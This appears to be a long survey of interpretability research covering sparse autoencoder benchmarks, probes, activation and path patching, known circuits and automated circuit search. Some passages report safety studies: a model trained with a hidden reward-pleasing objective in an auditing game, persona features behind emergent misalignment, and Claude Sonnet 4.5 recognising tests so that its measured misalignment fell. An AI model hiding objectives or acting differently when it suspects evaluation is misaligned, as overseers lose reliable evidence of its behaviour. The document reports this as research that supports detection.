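In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited this benchmark, which he had helped to create. He recommends abandoning two of its measures, the gender test and a similar one called targeted probe perturbation. When he ablated 500 features at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. The targeted probe perturbation score was also very noisy. With 50 features ablated, one SAE averaged 0.094 over five runs that differed only in random seed, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

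The other measures can distinguish very different SAEs but mostly not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each, and on many measures a different variant scored best for each seed. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures, including the two that Chanin rejects. He didn't audit the absorption measure, so their lead on it is unaffected.

### AxBench: SAEs against simple baselines

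SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly compared SAEs with other methods, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept, written by language models.

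In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept, and was scored by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model had to follow an unrelated instruction while including the concept in its answer. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and its fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets 0.

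| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
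| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from bad feature descriptions. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words, without looking inside the model, did about as well. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. Difference of means beat SAEs at both detection and steering, and asking the model in plain English steered it better than every method that changes activations.

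Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted *AxBench* in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched Gemma Scope features with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on several forums, but below prompting. Randomly chosen features with the old descriptions did about as badly as in *AxBench*.

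So some SAE features steer well, although the published descriptions obscured this. But Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and needed a feature for each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept that their SAE represented badly. A user who needs to control one particular concept is in the same position as Wu and colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

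### Google DeepMind's probes for harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected SAEs to help with unfamiliar inputs, because they thought a classifier that relies on a few understandable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. In March 2025 they reported testing this idea with probes that detect harmful intent in users' prompts.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped to see an advantage. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when they were given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation, so the SAE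 had lost information that the task needed.

At about the same time, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets. They found no consistent advantage for SAEs, even in situations that ought to favour them, with few examples or many wrong labels. Google DeepMind then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

### Discovering concepts that nobody chose

These tests all start with a known concept and the labelled examples that a probe needs. Defenders of SAEs reply that an unsupervised method is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to label.

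In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models (the models that score answers during training) would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

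This shows that SAEs can help with an audit, but not that this audit needed them. The losing team had neither the model's activations nor the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to each one helped. A text search could also have found the training documents that described the supposed preferences of reward models. An SAE would be more useful to an auditor without access to the data, or when no document describes the problem.

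OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a more realistic example. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. One feature that became more active responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding the feature's direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced the misalignment.

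Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method to find a misalignment direction in a Qwen model, subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned answers. Ablating that direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in versions of the model fine-tuned on different data. The SAE also linked misalignment to villains in ordinary text, which suggests why training on insecure code has such broad effects. Similar evidence was available without an SAE, because some of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The SAE result is still useful as independent evidence, especially since a model may not write its reasons down.

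### Which features change the model's behaviour

Researchers who use SAEs for discovery often find several features that look alike and have to guess which one matters. In May 2026, Anthropic published preliminary work on this problem using features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates the model's MLPs. Two of these features activated on the word "green" and raised the logits of similar tokens. But when the model had to name the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

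The researchers explained the difference by looking at which later features each one tends to influence. The first was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second to features for hexadecimal colour codes. They therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

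The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. A score of 0 means Claude always put the right feature first, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average. With only the passages that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the connections to later features improved the score to 0.381, and adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose groups whose features were hard to tell apart. Still, researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and with only those passages Claude did barely better than chance.

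### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on safety problems, using whatever method worked. Nanda presented the same change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

SAEs were one of the team's main case studies. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but came to think that it learned very little from measuring this trade-off about what SAEs were good for. It learned far more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as the harmful-prompt probes. The team still recommends SAEs for exploring a model without a hypothesis, but advises people who know what they are looking for to build a labelled dataset.

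When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector.

Some readers objected that important discoveries rarely come from aiming at a measurable goal. One commenter asked whether Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team had anticipated this kind of objection in the post. It agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expected that too many already do, because they find such work appealing. Its members disagreed about the right balance. Another commenter, who had doubted the field for years, said the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

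*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that methods that look inside a model take more resources than prompting, and if researchers judge them only by their results on a task, they will keep the methods that improve a score, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. This is a real risk with *AxBench*, where prompting scores best without explaining anything. It applies less to the auditing game, where a team could win only by working out the model's objective. The DeepMind team cites that game as the kind of task it wants, and also accepts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a test of understanding.

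## Finding a circuit by hand: weights, attention patterns and activation patching

Researchers look for circuits to learn how a network combines its features into an answer, which even a complete list of those features wouldn't explain. They found the best-known circuits through slow manual work on one behaviour at a time. They read the weights between components, looked at which tokens each attention head attended to, and replaced activations to see how the output changed.

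### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different answers. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If we call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
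2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer, then repeat for other layers and positions.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The share that the patch recovers is

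(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The recovered share is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so this one activation carries most of what makes the model answer the two prompts differently.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probabilities because components add to the residual stream and therefore to the logits. If only two answers are possible, a component that raises the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the first answer from 50% to 88%. A component that raises it from 5 to 7 adds the same amount to the logit difference, but raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

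The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that breaks the model might make both answers equally likely, which gives a logit difference of 0. In the example above, that would count as recovering a third of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the individual answers too.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian finds components that represent the language. Neither change finds components that behave the same way on both prompts, such as one that makes the model answer with a place. By contrast, ablation removes all the information an activation carries, so it can't tell these kinds of information apart.

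### Why the two directions can disagree

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs the clean activation, whereas the procedure above tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B:

| How the model gets the answer | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
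|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The model loses the answer |
| Either A or B is enough | The model recovers the answer | No effect, because B is still clean |

*PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The table shows that this inference is too strong, because A is part of the circuit in both rows, but each direction of patching misses it in one of them.

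The result of patching a component also depends on its depth in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects both words. Copying only the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching from the random-word run into the clean run finds the head, the neuron and both words.

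### Path patching

Replacing a component's output affects everything that comes later, so ordinary patching can't show which later components matter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. To measure how much head A matters to a later head B directly, they

1. save the activations from both prompts,
2. run the clean prompt with A at its corrupted value and all other heads fixed at their clean values, and record the input that B would get,
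3. run the clean prompt once more, changing only B's input to the recorded one, and measure the output.

Suppose A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and 2 more through B. Patching A in the ordinary way lowers the logit difference by 3. Patching only the direct path from A to the output lowers it by 1, and patching only the path from A to B lowers it by 2.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. A researcher lists all the paths they think matter, feeds a different input into the rest, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This tests an explanation of a whole circuit at once.

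Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving to single heads and finally to paths. In large models, researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches quickly.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers found the first detailed circuits by reading weights. The weights described near the beginning, between an early curve detector and a later one, are one step in a longer circuit that starts at the pixels. InceptionV1's first layer has filters that respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and early curves, and finally into ten curve detectors in layer 3b.

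At each step, the positive weights follow the shape that the later neuron detects. A curve detector, for example, has positive weights for line detectors whose angles match the curve's angle at each point. The ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one covers most of the rest.

The weights are easy to use here because a neuron's activation before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If two line detectors have activations of 2 and 3, and their weights to a curve detector are 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6 to its sum. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly which earlier neurons made the curve detector respond to an image.

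An explanation of the weights also depends on the neurons' labels being right. In the image-sorting check from *Curve Detectors* mentioned earlier, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. By a conservative count, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation, and many of the other images contained faint curves he had missed. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. However, tiny changes to a drawing could change the activation dramatically, so the neurons detect curves less reliably than their label suggests.

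In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their understanding of the circuit by building it themselves. They wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network with about 50,000 parameters according to the rules they had found, without any training. On drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much like the trained ones.

This is unusually good evidence, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not produce a working curve detector. The two networks may still differ in other ways, since drawn curves test only some of what the natural neurons respond to in photographs.

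Later work found that the circuit was incomplete. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find extra curve detectors, which fill some of the gaps in the range of orientations the ten neurons cover. The original account of the ten neurons still seems right.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known circuit in language models. They continue a pattern of the form "A B … A" with "B". For example, GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". After "N" alone, it predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy", but it gives "athan" a much higher probability after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N".

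Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 by analysing the weights of two-layer models without MLPs:

1. At "athan", a head in the first layer attends to the token before it and adds the information "the previous token was N" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "N", a head in the second layer has a query that matches any position where the previous token was "N". It therefore attends to "athan".
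3. This second head, the induction head, copies "athan" and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head depends on the first head's output. The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same behaviour in larger models. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar phrases. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and made the model more likely to predict that token.

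They also proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. For induction heads to have this effect in ordinary text, many of them would have to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head could help with translation, for example, by finding the corresponding word in the other language and copying the meaning of what came next.

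Olsson and colleagues drew much of their evidence from how models change during training. They studied 34 transformers and found that in-context learning improved abruptly early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump there. One-layer models had no such bump. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted the bump, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with it.

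They also ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In their view, there is strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without MLPs. For large models, the evidence for this claim is only correlational, and other useful mechanisms could have developed at the same time. The evidence that induction heads exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much in-context learning they produce.

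Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the heads' effect the simple mechanism explains. They used a two-layer model without MLPs, where it ought to work best, and added further paths step by step:

| What the induction heads can use | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only the simple mechanism | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens as processed by other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also a few earlier tokens, to match longer patterns | 55.2% |
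| Also information about which tokens tend to repeat | 73.5% |

A score of 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it gives the same loss as the original model on every token. This is a demanding standard, so 28.2% doesn't refute the proposed mechanism. But the heads do more than the textbook account implies. One of them also copies words that are likely to be repeated, such as names, whether or not the preceding token matches.

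Researchers have since studied why induction heads appear so suddenly. Sawant and Krejčí describe a method called clamping, which holds chosen activations fixed while a model trains. Researchers used it to divide the circuit into three parts and study how each contributes to the heads' sudden appearance.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues chose a task with more steps. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. It only needs to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

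GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. It may have used different sentences or a stricter standard, such as requiring the right name to have the highest logit of any token.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads:

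| Type of head | Number | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
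| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Help copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked the labels in several ways, including a test of whether the name mover heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name, applied each head's weights as if it attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

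The S-inhibition heads send two signals about "John", one for the name itself and one for the position where it first appeared. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The circuit therefore relies more on the position signal than on the name signal. The induction heads supply the position signal here, instead of predicting the next token as they usually do.

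The whole circuit then had to pass three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** does the circuit do the task about as well as the full model? With every other head replaced by its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.
- **Completeness:** if the same heads are missing from both the circuit and the full model, do the two still perform alike? They did for random groups and for whole types of head. But when the researchers searched for the worst groups, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.
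- **Minimality:** does every head contribute? With a suitable choice of other heads removed, each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The circuit clearly failed the hardest version of the completeness test, so it doesn't contain everything the model uses. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the full model's logit difference, within 0.1, but did worse on the easier completeness tests. The effects of leaving out helpful and harmful heads can cancel, so a good faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that errors on different sentences can cancel in the average.

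The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

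The account mostly leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The sentences also came from only 15 templates, so the circuit may not explain how the model handles names in ordinary text.

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2023) later reproduced the circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and found that about 78% of its heads overlapped with those used for a different task, naming the colours of objects. At least some of what researchers learned from these artificial sentences therefore applies beyond them.

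### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behavior. Some heads that had contributed slightly became the main contributors, and one of the negative name movers began to increase the logit difference.

This is a serious problem for ablation, because removing a very important component can make it seem unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that later components made up for about 70% of what an ablation removed. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

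Path patching avoids the problem when researchers measure a head's direct effect on the output, because they hold the other heads at their normal values, so the backup heads can't respond. Ablating several heads together can also reveal the redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

It isn't obvious whether backup heads belong in the circuit. They contribute little to the output when the model runs normally, so an explanation of the model's usual computation could leave most of them out, but one meant to predict the effects of an ablation has to include them. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that backup heads don't fit well into the usual definition of a circuit.

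Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in models trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

The most complete explanations are of tiny networks trained on a single mathematical task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113).

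Addition on an ordinary clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. On the clock face, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3.

The network does something similar. It represents a number a by the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. It then adds the angles of a and b with two identities from trigonometry:

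cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With w = 2π/113, a neighbouring answer scores 0.998, almost as high. With w twenty times as large, it scores only 0.44, but some more distant answers score nearly 1. The network avoids both problems by adding up the scores for several values of w, since only the correct answer scores 1 for all of them.

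Nanda, Chan and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations, and confirmed their role by ablating particular frequencies. They also used the circuit to explain why the network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. Their measurements showed that the circuit had been growing gradually long before this, and that the sudden improvement came as the network removed what it had memorised.

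In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that solve the same task differently. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of adding the angles.

On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all have the same sum modulo 12, namely 6. Their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The first two midpoints are in the direction of 3, with the second closer to the centre, and the third is on the opposite side, towards 9. Every other sum has its own line, and these lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side, and its ReLUs can do this by computing absolute values.

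In the clock algorithm, the score for the correct answer doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are, but in the pizza algorithm it is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The pizza score therefore almost vanishes when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and the network has to rely on circles with other values of w. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell which algorithm a network had learned.

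Small changes in architecture affected which algorithm a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with attention fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza. Some learned both in parallel or developed more complicated procedures. Finding circles in a network's representation of numbers therefore isn't enough to identify its algorithm. The result also counts against the strongest form of the universality claim in *Zoom In*, because these networks learned similar features from the same task but connected them into different circuits.

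## Automated circuit search and how circuits are scored

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, so testing each of them on 100 prompts would take over three million runs. Larger models have more connections, and each run takes more compute. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search, first by copying what people do by hand and then by estimating the effects of many patches at once.

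### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the manual work into three steps: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it, choosing the components to treat as nodes, and patching until only the important connections are left. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step:

1. Start with all the model's connections, and save its activations on corrupted prompts.
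2. Take the component nearest the output. Choose one of its incoming connections and replace what it carries with the saved activation.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then for every earlier component. The connections that remain are the circuit.

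The distance is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the threshold τ is 0.05 and the distance so far is 0.10, a cut that raises the distance to 0.12 becomes permanent, but one that raises it to 0.30 doesn't. Ten cuts that each add 0.02 can therefore raise the distance by 0.2, even though none reaches the threshold alone.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

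The algorithm was less reliable on other tasks. It missed the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit when it used the logit difference, because removing a harmful head doesn't reduce performance. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny networks with known circuits, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the result also depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

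### Attribution patching

ACDC still needs a run of the model for each connection. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. If an activation changes only slightly, the output changes by roughly the change in the activation times the slope:

effect of the patch ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

The gradient lists how fast the chosen measure changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose the clean activation is (3, 1), the corrupted one is (1, 2), and the gradient of the logit difference is (0.5, −0.2). Patching in the corrupted activation changes the coordinates by −2 and 1, so it should change the logit difference by about −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2.

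Backpropagation computes the gradients for all activations together, so a pair of prompts needs only one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, however many connections the model has. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied this to connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from one component to another, EAP multiplies the change in the first component's output by the gradient at the second component's input. It then keeps the connections whose estimates have the largest absolute values.

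EAP matched circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of the effects of patching were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues got better results by using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

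### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

The estimate fails badly when the slope at the clean activation doesn't represent the slope further away. Suppose the loss depends on a single activation z, and equals 2.5 − z when z is below 2.5 and 0 otherwise. If the clean value is 5 and the corrupted value is 0, patching raises the loss from 0 to 2.5. But the slope at 5 is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of (0 − 5) × 0 = 0 and would discard an important connection.

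Integrated gradients, an older method for measuring the importance of inputs, averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the slopes are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. The estimate becomes (0 − 5) × (−0.4) = 2, much closer to the real effect of 2.5. Using more points would bring it closer still.

Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods in EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at every connection, rather than varying each activation separately. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence. Ordinary EAP can't use it because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every connection.

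EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching were compared on six tasks in GPT-2 small by ablating everything outside each circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On the indirect-object task, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits chosen by activation patching soon passed 80%.

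EAP-IG's advantage over EAP came from ranking the few most important connections better, since it didn't consistently estimate the effects of patches more accurately. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a 2026 paper, proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes.

### Edge pruning

All of these methods judge connections one at a time, although the effect of removing one can depend on which others are already gone. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the connections together. They give each connection a number m between 0 and 1, called a mask, and let the connection carry

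m × clean activation + (1 − m) × corrupted activation

Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. It aims to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible towards 0. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1, and the connections whose masks equal 1 form the circuit.

The table compares three methods on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's connections. A lower KL divergence is better.

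| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The ACDC and EAP circuits both did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69. Edge pruning had some advantage because it trains the masks to minimise the same divergence, though the final scores came from separate test sentences. The comparison didn't include EAP-IG.

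Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with about 3.9 million connections, using 32 H100 processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples, a circuit of 1,041 connections was 79.25% accurate, against 82% for the full model. Despite this similar accuracy, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% of the time. The circuit is small relative to the model but still hard to interpret, and the researchers examined only one region of it.

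### CircuitLasso

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which finds circuits from recorded activations without intervening on the model. It uses linear regression across many inputs to predict each later component's activation from those of earlier components, with an L1 penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. If the result for component C is 0.8 × A + 0 × B, the circuit has a connection from A to C but not from B to C.

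They tested it on InterpBench, a set of small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain known circuits. An error here is a connection the method wrongly includes or leaves out.

| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. Most of its errors were missing connections. The speed matters most for sparse autoencoder features, which can number in the tens of thousands at each layer.

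The drawback is that regression finds correlations, which may not be causal. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected an SAE feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and suggest it arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They also warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. A connection from CircuitLasso therefore still needs to be tested by intervention.

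### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Without a known circuit to compare with, researchers have to score a circuit by how it behaves. The usual score for faithfulness is

(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference. If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model −1, faithfulness is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's score by the full model's, which would give 0.67 here.

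To test whether a circuit is complete, Yin and colleagues ablate it and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the rest shouldn't be able to do the task, so the ideal score is 0. This test takes less compute than the one Wang and colleagues ran on the indirect-object circuit.

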